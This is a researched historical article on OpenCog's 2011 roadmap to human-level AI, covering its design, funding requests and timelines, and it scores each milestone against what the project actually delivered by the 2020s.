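# The 2011 OpenCog roadmap to human-level AI: what it promised and what happened

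## What was OpenCog, and why did its makers expect it to reach human-level AI?

OpenCog is an open-source software project for building a machine with general intelligence, launched in 2008 by the mathematician Ben Goertzel and his collaborators. Around the start of 2011 they published a twelve-year roadmap that ran from a toddler-like video-game character to human-level AI by 2019-2021, followed by self-improvement. The roadmap was based on OpenCogPrime (later CogPrime), Goertzel's design for a complete mind. His team planned to build that mind in OpenCog, which other people could also use for other purposes.

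OpenCog's makers called their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a draft funding proposal from 2011, Goertzel and Yu used the term for systems with general intelligence as broad as that of humans. They contrasted it with "narrow AI", which matches or beats people at one kind of task but cannot apply that skill to other kinds. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could only play chess. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but engineers would have had to reprogram much of it for use in medicine. Goertzel and Yu compared this to operating on a person's brain before each new kind of job.

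*CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012), a long overview of the design, gave a working definition of general intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments ...". Goertzel pointed out that with unlimited computing power, a trivially simple program could be as intelligent as anyone liked. Most of the difficulty was in achieving general intelligence with the limited power of real computers.

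OpenCog was Goertzel's third large attempt at human-level AI. In the first, according to his account in *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), his company Webmind tried in the late 1990s to run swarms of pattern-recognising programs across the internet, but the technology of the time was inadequate. Webmind worked on the system from 1997 to 2001 and, according to OpenCog's twelve-year roadmap, at times had more than 40 research staff. The second was the Novamente Cognition Engine, a more centralised, proprietary system that Goertzel's firm Novamente LLC also used for paying customers in data analysis, bioinformatics and language processing. In 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, created OpenCog from cleaned-up portions of that code.

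### The parts

Goertzel started from the idea that a mind has several kinds of memory (for facts, skills, episodes, sensations, goals, and what deserves attention) and that each kind needs its own method of learning. He wanted these methods to interact, so most of them were to read from and write to one shared store.

OpenCog stores knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links, both of which the project calls Atoms. Nodes stand for things, concepts, words or procedures, and links stand for relations among them. A link can join more than two nodes or point at another link, so the network can hold statements about statements. To record that cats eat mice, the software links the node for "eat" to an ordered pair of nodes, "cat" and "mouse". Each Atom also has a numerical truth value, which gives a probability and the weight of evidence behind it, and a numerical attention value,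 which gives the Atom's importance now and in the long run.

Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN, does the reasoning. It takes in Atoms with their truth values and produces new links or better estimates for existing ones. To estimate how likely it is that A implies B, PLN lists the combinations of inference rule and stored fact that might give an answer, rates each one's chance of success by comparing it with earlier inferences, and repeats the procedure on the promising ones, which can produce many more combinations each round.

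MOSES learns skills. Given a way to score performance on a task, it produces a small program that scores well. It keeps a population of candidate programs and rewrites them into a standard form so they are easier to compare. It then generates new candidates from the statistics of what worked, with a penalty for length. The search is hard because the number of possible programs rises very fast as programs get longer.

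Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) sets priorities for the other methods. It uses records of which Atoms have been useful, individually and together, to assign importance values and create association links. Atoms that helped to reach a goal receive an artificial currency and pass some of it to associated Atoms. Atoms with high short-term importance get processor time, and a forgetting routine deletes those with little long-term importance or moves them to disk.

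The last major part, DeSTIN, is a layered vision system that Itamar Arel created outside the project, at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. It takes in raw images and video and finds regularities in space and time. The objects and events it recognised would then enter the AtomSpace as Atoms. Goertzel wanted something like it because he doubted that OpenCog's own learning methods could handle raw sensor data in real time. In 2011 the connection was still only planned. OpenCog's *Roadmap*, the detailed plan for 2011-2012 on the project's wiki, says that BLISS, a robot laboratory at Xiamen University, was sponsoring DeSTIN vision work "with a view toward integration".

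### Cognitive synergy

PLN and MOSES are both prone to combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities multiply until no computer can search them all. Goertzel's idea, cognitive synergy, was that different methods get stuck in different places, so one can help another if they share a memory. He did not claim to have solved the problem within either method.

His example is a robot in a preschool that has to judge whether a new visitor, Bob, will become a regular. PLN tries every decent line of reasoning and reaches no confident answer. The software then gives MOSES a list of people who became regulars and a list of people who did not, and MOSES evolves a program that tells them apart. Suppose it finds that older men in ties seldom come back. Bob is an older man in a tuxedo, so the rule does not quite apply, but PLN can extend it to him because a tuxedo, like a tie, is formal dress.

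The help was meant to be mutual. *Validating an Integrated Cognitive Architecture via Intelligence Testing with Virtual Animals*, a later funding proposal by Goertzel, Harrigan and Bach, describes a virtual parrot. MOSES has learned one program for getting a ball out of a hole with a stick and another for getting out a block. PLN would generalise the two into a procedure for any object, while ECAN would steer PLN toward the inferences worth making.

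This example, with invented numbers, illustrates the gain the designers hoped for. A game character wants an object that hangs out of reach, and there are loose blocks on the ground. The character can choose from ten actions at each moment and must perform eight in the right order to succeed.

- Program search alone faces 10⁸, or 100 million, candidate sequences. If the character can simulate a hundred of them a second, a full search takes eleven and a half days.
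- Suppose the character has seen someone else climb a step to reach something. PLN infers that getting higher helps, and splits the goal into two parts of four actions each: put a block under the object, then climb up and grab. The search shrinks to 10⁴ + 10⁴ = 20,000 sequences, or 200 seconds.
- ECAN has meanwhile raised the importance of everything to do with blocks and climbing, so that the search considers only four actions at each moment. That leaves 4⁴ + 4⁴ = 512 sequences, or about five seconds.

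In 2012 Goertzel listed this task among his team's current work, along with a harder variant in which the character has nothing to build steps from and must find another way up, such as asking someone tall for help.

The arithmetic exaggerates the benefit, though. Nearly all of the saving comes from the split into two parts, and PLN has to find that split through a search that has its own combinatorial explosion. If ECAN discards an action that the solution needs, the character never reaches the object. MOSES also does not try sequences blindly, so 100 million overstates how badly it would do alone. Whether synergy works therefore depends on how often one method's hint saves another more time than the hint took to produce, which only experiments can determine.

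### One mind for two kinds of body

Goertzel wanted his system to develop somewhat as a child does, by acting in a world and talking to people in it. He argued that human intelligence is adapted to the environment in which it evolved, and that programming all of those adaptations by hand would be inordinately hard. He thought it would be easier to give the system roughly human senses and movements and let it learn. He considered a body a "dramatic convenience", though not strictly necessary.

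Goertzel and Yu proposed that the same OpenCog system control two bodies, a character in a Minecraft-like game and a small humanoid robot, and combine what it learned from each. Neither kind of body was good enough alone, because virtual worlds lacked the richness of the physical world and the available robots lacked robust sensors and hands. In the game, the system could practise elaborate building projects that no affordable robot could manage, while the robot would let it see real objects through a camera.

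Transferring what a character learned in a game to a robot is a sensible response to the shortage of good bodies, but it depends heavily on perception. In a game, software can convert the scene into Atoms directly. A robot has to find a block in an image before it can use anything the character learned about blocks. Goertzel suspected that a simple connection, with DeSTIN as a black box between OpenCog and the robot, would give reasonable results, but that robust behaviour would need close feedback between seeing and reasoning. He also conceded in 2012 that neither virtual worlds nor robots were yet quite adequate for developing human-level AGI. He expected both to improve over the next decade for reasons unrelated to AGI, and advised AGI researchers to work on the mind in the meantime.

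### Why they expected it so soon

The case for a short timetable began with Goertzel's explanation of why AI had failed to produce general intelligence. He thought the early researchers had lacked the computers and the knowledge of cognition, and their successors had retreated to narrow tasks. By 2011 hardware was better and the field had plenty of good algorithms. He thought the missing step was to integrate several of them more closely than anyone had before, and CogPrime was a plan for doing that.

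He and his colleagues also regarded the design as essentially finished. Goertzel and Yu could point to a 900-page draft manuscript, *Building Better Minds*, that spelled it out. In *AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*, Goertzel (2013) wrote "we have completed a full design", but added that it left many medium- and lower-level problems of algorithms and implementation open. Whether such a design counts as complete depends on how hard those problems are, and some of them might have needed research of their own.

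Goertzel considered OpenCog's design finished, and wrote in 2012 that human-level AGI therefore required "not a new scientific breakthrough, nor a miracle" but several years of sustained work by a moderate-sized team, followed by an education for the resulting system. OpenCog's developers had been similarly confident in their plan for 2009-2011, which said that the software already contained all the ingredients for simple, commonsense conversation in a virtual world and that what remained was "just" some extending, tuning and integrating. But the remaining tasks included finishing PLN and ECAN, and the developers acknowledged that the system could not yet produce any language.

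Goertzel and Yu estimated that the existing code covered roughly 40% of the design, and proposed to write the other 60% in four years with about 15 full-time staff, or some 60 person-years. They did not explain how they had arrived at 40%, or whether it measured components, code or effort. If the first 40% took the three years from 2008, the rest would take four and a half years at the same pace, close to what they proposed. But much of the 2008 code came from Novamente, which had begun in 2001. Counting from then, the first 40% took ten years, and the rest would take fifteen unless a bigger team went faster. Even an accurate 40% would measure progress toward a mind only if the design was right.

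The final step was from child to adult. Goertzel believed that a system able to handle a request such as "build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before" would already have all the basic components of an adult mind and the interactions between them. He expected the remaining work to be substantial but easier. His 2013 proposal allowed five years to reach the level of a young child and three more to reach that of an adult.

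### What the evidence consisted of

Much of the support for this was theoretical. In his 2012 overview, Goertzel listed 14 claims and said that a reader who accepted them should probably accept the approach as viable. He acknowledged that he had argued for most of them only heuristically, because mathematics could not yet analyse such systems and his team had not built and taught enough of CogPrime to test it. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being right, there would be only about a 23% chance that all 14 were right. Goertzel argued that the project could survive some mistakes, because a partial success would show how to repair the design. That is a fair defence of the research programme but a weaker one of its dates, because repairs take time.

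Some of OpenCog's components had already produced results. Novamente had used MOSES, the most mature component, in commercial work on genetics and finance, where Goertzel and colleagues reported that it did better than standard genetic programming, the usual way of evolving programs. PLN, together with the project's language software, had generated biological hypotheses from the abstracts of medical papers. By the project's own definition, though, these were successes of narrow AI. They showed that the components were useful, which gave some reason to build with them but little reason to expect the resulting system to reach human-level AI.

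The prototypes came closer to the goal. In 2007 and 2008 the team used an OpenCog variant to control virtual dogs that learned new behaviours by imitation and reward, responded to commands and questions in English, and explored their world unprompted. Goertzel acknowledged that they were not nearly as intelligent as real dogs. In 2009 and 2010 OpenCog controlled a small humanoid robot, a Nao, through what he called an extremely simplistic link to the robot's perception and movement software.

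Nobody had a complete working system. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) presented synergy as a hypothesis, and a year later Goertzel wrote that he had proved no theorems about it and had observed it only in simple cases. Six years after the roadmap, *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) formally defined synergy in terms of processes that help each other when they get stuck. According to the virtual-parrot proposal, which cites work from 2014, PLN, MOSES and ECAN had still not worked together on any single task.

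Goertzel's reason for this gap follows from the design. If intelligence comes from the interaction of the parts, then testing PLN or MOSES in isolation reveals little about the whole. He wrote that a meaningful test would be hard until nearly all of the system existed and ran together. Component results, good or bad, could therefore neither confirm nor refute the design, so anyone deciding in 2011 whether to believe the timetable had to judge it mainly on the strength of the theory.

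## What did the roadmap promise, and on what conditions?

OpenCog's twelve-year roadmap is only about three pages long. It starts with a short history of the project, then lists 31 items in six dated stages. The table gives all 31 in shortened form, sorted by whether an outsider could tell if OpenCog had done them.

| Stage | An outsider could check | Too vague to score |
|---|---|---|
| 2011-12: A Proto-AGI Virtual Agent | Dialogue in simple English; answers about relations between things that the character has not observed directly; recognition of objects and events through DeSTIN; integration with OpenBiomind, a genomics program, for learning about learning; version 1.0 | "Toddler-level" intelligence for game characters; a focus on robust, flexible, interactive learning |
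| 2013-14: A Complete, Integrated Proto-AGI Mind | Agents that learn from each other's experience; reasoning and program learning with higher-order functions (functions that act on other functions); robot control in the Xiamen laboratory; a permanent OpenCog store that new copies synchronise with; version 2.0; a place in advanced AI courses at six or more universities | Language skills that change with experience; "scalable" question answering over a large body of knowledge; research toward a single rule engine |
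| 2015-16: Advanced Learning and Reasoning | Reasoning that combines research papers with scientific datasets; humanoid robots working outside the laboratory; full feedback from thinking to perception and movement | Virtual agents that "flexibly" pick up language and knowledge from people; first experiments with automated laboratory equipment; first experiments with theorem-proving |
| 2017-18: AGI Experts | An artificial scientist that runs a small molecular biology laboratory alone and describes its results in English; a service robot that does basic household tasks | A virtual assistant that gives "intelligent guidance as needed" |
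| 2019-21: Full-On Human Level AGI | The 2017-18 specialists merged into one system; an assessment, with advice from the Singularity Institute, of whether the system's goals would stay stable as it modified itself | Lessons in programming, so that the system can improve "aspects" of its own implementation |
| 2021-23: Advanced Self-Improvement | Trials of self-improvement in constrained environments, with further study of AI risk | More computer science, for "more significant" self-improvement; training in further areas of science and industry |

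An outsider could check 19 of these items, and the other 12 are too vague to score, though a few could go either way. "Initial experimentation" with theorem-proving is in the right-hand column because almost any attempt would satisfy it. The universities item is in the middle column because anyone can count courses, but the developers wrote only that they would "seek to establish" OpenCog there, so strictly speaking they just had to try. The artificial scientist and the household robot are the best items for scoring because their outcomes are clear, such as whether the laboratory runs without people.

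The most important stage, "Full-On Human Level AGI", has no such test. The developers could have completed all three items under that heading without building anything as intelligent as a person. Merging a laboratory scientist, a household robot and an office assistant might produce one program that is good at three jobs. The developers evidently expected more. In the toddler proposal, Goertzel and Yu predicted that combining such specialists would ultimately produce the common sense of an ordinary human, along with specialised abilities beyond the human level. That is a hypothesis about the design, so a reader who wanted to judge whether the 2021 target was met would have needed a test of human-level intelligence from another source.

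Safety work appeared explicitly only from 2019, although the developers added a note that they meant to keep ethics in mind throughout.

### The first two years in detail

The two-year plan was far more specific. OpenCog's developers listed five versions of the software with a date for each, and warned that the version numbers would not necessarily match public releases.

Version 0.4, an internal milestone for 15 July 2011, was a demonstration for that summer's AGI conference at Google's offices in Mountain View. A single game character would learn from a human player in a simple world of blocks. It would copy what the player did, apply lessons from one challenge to another and plan its actions. It would also ask and answer questions in rudimentary English and express its emotional state. The developers wanted a video of five to ten minutes and a live demonstration, which they did not expect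 to be very robust. They knew that AI researchers had been building programs for toy block worlds for decades. They insisted that theirs was different because the character would learn its behaviour instead of following rules written by a programmer.

Version 0.5, a public alpha release planned for 1 October 2011, would make the same abilities more reliable and add an installable package and tutorials for newcomers. MOSES would also start learning the character's behaviour, replacing hill-climbing, a simpler method that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help.

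In version 0.6, due on 1 March 2012, the character would play hide-and-seek. To hide well, it has to work out what the seeker can see and is likely to think, so the game tests whether the character can model another mind. Between rounds the characters would build block structures, which would give them better hiding places and let the developers test spatial reasoning. Version 0.7, due on 1 June 2012, would do much the same things more robustly. Version 1.0, due on 31 December 2012, would be an engine others could use to develop AI and create game characters.

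Cognitive synergy came late in this sequence. ECAN was to start guiding PLN's reasoning in version 0.6, and PLN and MOSES were to start learning from each other's results only in version 1.0. The first serious test of synergy, the central hypothesis of the design, would therefore come at about the time the developers released the finished engine. They then allowed two years to turn the engine into "a complete, integrated proto-AGI mind", which left very little time to fix problems if the test went badly.

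### What the dates depended on

The developers attached three caveats to the twelve-year roadmap. First, OpenCog had several funders with their own goals, so some tasks would come earlier or later than planned. Second, the developers could have begun many of the 2013-14 tasks already, but lacked the staff. They thought sufficient funding might accelerate the schedule "somewhat", though they had not put much effort into working out by how much. Third, the dates assumed that the design in *Building Better Minds* was at least approximately correct. If it was "profoundly incorrect or incomplete", they might have to revise and extend the timeline substantially.

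The caveat about staff matters for any later argument about money, because the developers had already allowed for being short-handed when they chose the dates. They presented extra money as a way to beat those dates. The correctness of the design was the only condition whose failure they expected to cause a substantial delay.

The two-year plan was more explicit. The OpenCog team expected to reach most of the milestones with the funding they already had, including a Hong Kong government grant for intelligent game characters. The exceptions were broadly in computer vision and language, where they hoped to hire staff with the proceeds of a 2011 fundraising drive. A failed drive would therefore excuse missing vision and weak conversation, but not obviously the lack of a version 1.0 or of a hide-and-seek player, which mostly required work on planning, attention and reasoning.

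OpenCog's developers did not make human-level AGI by 2021 conditional on a large new budget in either document. A twelve-year plan does assume continued funding, and they probably expected funding to grow. Goertzel and Yu hoped that a convincing artificial toddler would be a "Sputnik of AGI", after which companies and governments would want to pay for the rest. But that money would result from early success, so the early stages had to come before it.

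One of the developers in Hong Kong was more cautious in public. In the LessWrong comments on Kruel's post *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, a sceptic with a software background compared building AGI with current programming tools to building an aeroplane with Neolithic ones. The sceptic argued that OpenCog could succeed only if a program simple enough for today's methods existed and the project's leaders had the right idea of how to write it, and called that combination "vanishingly unlikely". Another commenter objected that people understand both aeroplanes and Neolithic tools, but nobody understands AGI well enough to be that confident about what it requires.

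The developer similarly split the question into whether the design would work once built and whether the team could build and test it within a decade. On the first, the developer offered intuitive arguments, mathematics and experimental results, but conceded that these were not a formal proof. On the second, the developer thought the work might take years longer than intended, or even years less, but was unlikely to take more than about 20 years "given adequate funding".

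The twenty-year estimate, which was conditional on funding, runs from 2011 to 2031, a decade past the roadmap's date. A commenter who put the chance of AGI within the decade at about 12% called the claim "Ambitious—but not that extraordinary". That estimate is less hostile than it sounds, since someone who gave the design a 35% chance of being right, and the team a 35% chance of finishing on time if it was, would reach the same figure. The roadmap gave no probabilities, so a reader could not tell whether it presented 2021 as likely or merely possible.

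### What they asked funders for

The funding requests included budgets and yearly targets. They became public with the files on the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that accompanied *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter from the Department of Justice to Congress.

In the toddler proposal, Goertzel and Yu asked for $750,000 a year for four years, starting in January 2012. Most of it, $575,000 a year, would go on staff. The price was low because the team would work in Hong Kong, where they budgeted $25,000 a year for a new developer. They set these targets for the system's behaviour:

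- **2012:** hold simple English conversations about its surroundings, and build with blocks to reach something high, hide from an attacker or bridge a gap.
- **2013:** form new concepts when it needs them. A system that had never seen a small animal would watch one for a while, then follow or catch it on request and describe what it was doing. It would apply what it had learned to a second kind of animal.
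- **2014:** work out what to do with an object it had only heard or read about, and use in the robot laboratory what it had learned in the game, or the reverse.
- **2015:** invent structures unlike any it had seen and explain why it built them, and learn games such as tag or hide-and-seek from watching and talking.

These milestones are better than most in the roadmap because several describe a situation an examiner could set up. Goertzel and Yu also warned that tuning the system to the listed tasks would produce an interesting artificial toddler but a poor basis for AGI.

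They fit awkwardly with the other plans, though. The roadmap had "toddler-level" game characters by the end of 2012, whereas the proposal had an artificial three- or four-year-old in 2015. Part of the difference is that the proposal also covered robots and was more exact about the age. Hide-and-seek also moved from March 2012 to 2015, but the task was now to learn the game from other players. That is much harder than playing it after developers have spent months preparing a character for it, and a much better sign of general intelligence.

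In February 2013 Goertzel asked Epstein's foundation for $480,000 over two years to add to a Hong Kong government grant. His proposal, *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, aimed to have a humanoid robot score high on the WPPSI, an IQ test for preschool children, without being trained specifically for it. He described this as an initial step toward a robot with the general abilities of a three-year-old.

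A much larger request followed in December, when Goertzel (2013), in *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*, asked for $80 million to employ 80 scientists and engineers for eight years. He also offered a cheaper version at $2.5-3 million a year, with perhaps 15 experts in the US or somewhere equally expensive and the rest of the team in places like Addis Ababa.

Some of the increase came from American salaries, which he put at $100,000 per person including overheads, and some from added work on genomics, theorem-proving and automated programming. But the estimated effort had also grown, from about 60 person-years in the toddler proposal to about 400 for the first five years. The team responsible for integrating the mind would alone have used 125 person-years, about twice as many as the whole toddler project.

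### The end date stayed where it was

If the eight-year project had begun at the start of 2014, a system at the level of a three- to five-year-old would have been due by the end of 2018 and an adult-level one by the end of 2021. The child-level date was three years later than the roadmap's, but the adult-level date was still within the period the roadmap had given.

| Plan | Child level | Adult human level | Money sought |
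|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog, twelve-year roadmap | 2011-12 (game characters only) | 2019-21 | No figure |
| Goertzel and Yu, toddler proposal | 2015 | "Human Level Plus" around 2023 | $3 million, for the child level only |
| Goertzel, December 2013 | End of 2018 | End of 2021 | $80 million |

Goertzel kept the end date by shortening the last step. An artificial child in 2015 would have had up to six years to reach human level by 2021, and now it had three. On an intelligence test in the game world, the system was to perform like a five-year-old in the fifth year, an eight-year-old in the sixth and an adult in the seventh. Its conversation was to improve from a ten-year-old's level to an adult's in the eighth year alone. The last three years were to be spent mostly on teaching, but his team had no experience of educating an artificial child, and he acknowledged that it was difficult to project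 how fast such a system would learn.

In July 2014, Goertzel and Yu presented a similar roadmap, *From here to AGI*, at a neural networks conference in Beijing. They described existing architectures of this kind as partially implemented and inadequately tested, and acknowledged the "profound difficulty" of estimating the time required. They still projected that the work could be finished in "a decade or less", that is, by 2024.

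The target eventually moved to human-level AGI "by 2025 to 2030" in *Project PrimeAGI*, an undated set of slides for investors. The slides mention the billion dollars committed to OpenAI, so they date from December 2015 at the earliest. The immediate request was for $6 million over three years to build a robot head that could hold a simple conversation and understand who it was talking to. A robot that learned like a child would come in the next phase.

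## Which milestones did OpenCog reach?

OpenCog did not clearly reach any of the 19 milestones that an outsider could check. Its developers did part of the work for seven of them, mostly in robotics, genomics and the AtomSpace. They missed four, including both of the checkable "AGI experts" due by 2018. There is no public evidence that they reached the other eight. OpenCog developed its software in the open, so a major capability missing from the code was probably never built, but a university course could easily have gone unrecorded.

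Most of the evidence comes from the project itself. OpenCog (2011) described the first months of its Hong Kong game project in an interim report for Epstein's foundation. It later posted a notice on its main code repository listing the contents, and it sorted its components into active and abandoned ones on a 2024 project page. Goertzel (2026) describes the successor system in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*.

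| Stage | Milestone | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011-12 | Dialogue in simple English | Partly met | The main repository contains chatbots and what OpenCog called a "crude" language pipeline |
| 2011-12 | Answers about relations not directly observed | No evidence found | OpenCog reported a simple planner, but no such answers |
| 2011-12 | Recognition through DeSTIN | Partly met | OpenCog reported a conference paper on the connection |
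| 2011-12 | Integration with OpenBiomind | No evidence found | OpenCog listed a genomics system in 2024, but not this one |
| 2011-12 | Version 1.0 | No evidence found | OpenCog described its main repository as a "laboratory" |
| 2013-14 | Agents that learn from each other | No evidence found | |
| 2013-14 | Higher-order functions | Partly met | The AtomSpace's search tool grew into a programming framework, according to Goertzel and colleagues |
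| 2013-14 | Robot control in the Xiamen laboratory | Partly met | OpenCog listed code for robots, but those of Hanson Robotics |
| 2013-14 | Permanent shared store | Partly met | OpenCog listed disk storage and networking, but no permanent copy |
| 2013-14 | Version 2.0 | No evidence found | |
| 2013-14 | Place in courses at six universities | No evidence found | |
| 2015-16 | Reasoning from papers and datasets together | Partly met | Two companies used a genomics system that OpenCog called immature |
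| 2015-16 | Humanoid robots outside the laboratory | Partly met | The robot Sophia appeared in public, with OpenCog in a limited role |
| 2015-16 | Full feedback from thinking to perception and movement | No evidence found | OpenCog had a chatbot that could direct a robot's movements |
| 2017-18 | Artificial scientist | Not met | |
| 2017-18 | Household robot | Not met | |
| 2019-21 | Merger of the specialists | Not met | The specialists did not exist |
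| 2019-21 | Assessment of goal stability | No evidence found | |
| 2021-23 | Trials of self-improvement | Not met by 2023 | Goertzel described preliminary versions in 2026 |

### The game character, 2011-12

The Hong Kong project was OpenCog's main attempt at the first stage. It began in October 2010 as a collaboration between Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Novamente. The Hong Kong government paid 90% of the cost and Novamente paid the rest, about $40,000, which puts the total budget at roughly $400,000. The plan was to hire a team leader with a doctorate in AI, three more AI programmers, a game programmer and an artist. Visa problems slowed the hiring, and by May 2011 the staff had been there for only four to six months.

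By then they had connected OpenCog to Unity3D, a more powerful game engine than their old one, and had a crude block world modelled on Minecraft. New perception software recorded events in the game as logical statements in the AtomSpace. Another program searched those records for regularities, such as "Bob often hits me". A planner based on PLN could work out simple sequences of actions.

The team hoped to show the result at the AGI conference that August. The character, now a robot looking for batteries, would try to reach a high object, with and without blocks to climb on. The team warned in its interim report that this might take a month or two longer. It also acknowledged that a programmer could produce such behaviour "in a trivial and highly specialized way", but the aim was for the character to learn it by general methods from very little teaching. A video of a robot climbing blocks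 would therefore prove little unless viewers knew how much the programmers had prepared in advance.

The project's published test results concern emotion. OpenPsi, the team's new system for motivation, gave a character needs, such as water, company and certainty, that rose and fell with events. These needs affected what the character did, how alert it was and how readily it switched goals. *OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, 2013) describes tests in three scenarios, with the system controlling a virtual robot in the block world. It reports that the robot's emotions fitted the circumstances "quite well", and that emotions started, amplified themselves and then stabilised, as one psychological theory predicts. These results concern whether a character reacts suitably, and they do not show that it could learn to build a staircase.

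*Integrative General Intelligence for Controlling Game AI in a Minecraft-Like Environment* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) says the project was also meant to test cognitive synergy. The later virtual-parrot proposal confirms that the project did not get as far as testing it.

Version 1.0 was supposed to give game developers a usable engine by the end of 2012. An undated promotional text, *Science Funder Jeffrey Epstein Launches Radical Emotional Software for the Camilla Industry*, described three characters (a ghost, a robot and a girl), each with an AtomSpace of "hundreds" of Atoms. According to the text, the software was not yet on the market and the target was mid-2014. The team had working characters but apparently missed the 2012 deadline for the finished product.

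DeSTIN progressed even less visibly, and calling its milestones partly reached would be generous. In the two-year plan, OpenCog's developers aimed to have a version that could export its analysis of images by July 2011 and, by March 2012, a learning layer that would turn DeSTIN's internal patterns into concepts OpenCog could reason about. They had a paper on connecting the two systems accepted in 2011. But *CogBot*, an undated funding proposal, described the link as a design that still needed implementing, to be tested with a humanoid robot in a preschool setting.

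OpenCog's developers and students repeatedly returned to block worlds. *Embodiment in the Minecraft Virtual World* (Sheneman, 2015) proposed a student project to connect OpenCog to Minecraft, with software to find paths and to place and remove blocks. A later project, ROCCA, used PLN and a pattern-finding program to control an agent in Minecraft. In the mailing-list discussion *Neural-symbolic approach to exploratory learning in MInecraft*, Goertzel (2022) announced another Minecraft agent, by his colleague Alexey Potapov, which combined neural networks with a temporary rule engine and did not use OpenCog.

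Goertzel described the planned next version as essentially a return to the Hong Kong work. He remembered an OpenCog planner by Shujing Ke, of the Hong Kong team, as a forerunner of Potapov's mix of navigation, planning and building. He wrote that the tools were now much better, and that researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, had still not solved the problems his team had been working on. He has a fair point that the problems are hard, but his account also suggests that OpenCog had not solved them by 2012.

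### Rule engines, robots and genomics, 2013-16

OpenCog's clearest success in the second stage was building the Unified Rule Engine, although the corresponding roadmap item was too vague to score. The roadmap called for research into a generic probabilistic rule engine that would unify several separate ones. A rule engine holds rules of the form "if these statements are true, conclude this one" and decides which to apply next. PLN came to depend on the Unified Rule Engine. A shared engine saves programmers from writing a new control mechanism for every set of rules, but it does not by itself remove the combinatorial explosion.

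Most of the robot work took place with Hanson Robotics, a maker of lifelike humanoid robots, rather than at the Xiamen laboratory. In a note reproduced by LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people, Goertzel described a Hong Kong government grant for 2013-14 that paid six programmers to develop OpenCog for toy robots. The robots were supposed to learn, communicate and bond emotionally with their owners. *Goertzel CV May 2021* lists him as Hanson's chief scientist from 2014 to 2019 and its chief science adviser until 2020.

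This work produced language software, several chatbots and programs for choosing a robot's next action, all of which are in the main repository. One chatbot, Ghost, can also take in visual information and control a robot's movements. It is compatible with ChatScript, a language in which people write conversational rules by hand. Such rules are practical for public robot demonstrations, but in 2011 the developers had promised learned behaviour.

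OpenPsi had also drifted from its original purpose. In the repository notice, OpenCog called it "a mashup of two unrelated ideas", namely a general system for selecting actions and a model of human psychology, and said the two still needed to be separated.

OpenCog's record on language learning is similar. The repository has programs that parse English, translate it into logic and generate sentences. They gave OpenCog some ability to converse, but the roadmap called for every level of the language system to change with experience. The 2024 page listed symbolic learning as active research.

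The companies MOZI and Rejuve.bio used an OpenCog-based system for genes and proteins. In 2024 OpenCog still listed it among its "immature, incomplete, promising projects". The system is relevant to the 2015-16 milestone, but there is no evidence that it could combine information from research papers with its own analysis of datasets. There is also no evidence of work on theorem-proving or automated laboratory equipment, though a small attempt may have gone unrecorded.

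### Sophia and the missing experts, 2017-18

The roadmap's third major product line, after game characters and science, was robots, and Hanson's Sophia became the most famous robot to use OpenCog. Sophia gave speeches and interviews around the world, but OpenCog did not always control the robot. CNBC reported in June 2018 that Sophia's software had three configurations: one for reciting prepared speeches, one for working as a chatbot and one for AI research. OpenCog was mainly part of the research configuration, so viewers could not tell from a stage appearance how much it contributed, if anything.

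Goertzel told The Verge in November 2017 that none of this was AGI, although he considered the combination of perception, movement and dialogue cutting-edge. He conceded that it was not ideal for people to think it was AGI, but he saw some benefit in that impression because a smiling robot face could persuade people that AGI was feasible when an explanation of logical inference could not.

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, was much harsher. In January 2018 he wrote that Sophia was to AI what conjuring is to real magic, and criticised the media for promoting it. Goertzel replied that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. They disagreed about whether the publicity was honest but hardly about the milestones, since Goertzel did not present Sophia as the general intelligence the roadmap was supposed to lead to.

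Sophia also did not do housework. Neither a household robot nor an artificial scientist appears in the repository notice or on the 2024 project page, and the developers would almost certainly have listed such achievements. The chatbots might count as progress toward the promised virtual assistant, but only because the roadmap described that assistant so vaguely.

### What became of the code

By the date the roadmap had set for human-level AI, OpenCog's developers were dismantling the project's main repository. They had moved the parts still in use to separate repositories. According to a notice in the main repository, its contents are obsolete as of 2021 and some of the code will not compile. OpenCog also wrote there that AGI was a stated goal of the project, but that the code in the main repository was "very far from that".

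On its 2024 page, OpenCog listed PLN, the Unified Rule Engine, attention allocation, MOSES, Ghost and the code for Sophia as abandoned or obsolete. It described robotics, finance, genomics and chatbots as "side quests", although the roadmap had made robots and biology part of the main route to AGI.

The page reflects one side of a divided project. Its contact is Linas Vepstas, who designed the AtomSpace's search tool, the Pattern Matcher, and it describes the AtomSpace as active, stable and supported. Goertzel's group had moved to Hyperon and planned to implement new versions of PLN, MOSES and ECAN there. The label "abandoned" therefore applies to the old programs but may not apply to the ideas behind them.

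In 2024, a version of MOSES adapted to the AtomSpace was still listed among the immature projects. This matters for cognitive synergy because it seems that MOSES had never fully moved into the memory it was supposed to share with PLN.

### Hyperon

Goertzel and colleagues said OpenCog was rewritten partly because it was hard to use and did not scale well. Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a software library for neural networks, but OpenCog was so much slower that the combination was inefficient, especially when the networks ran on graphics processors. By about 2020 several developers wanted to rebuild the system almost from scratch. They kept the AtomSpace and the main theories of mind, including cognitive synergy.

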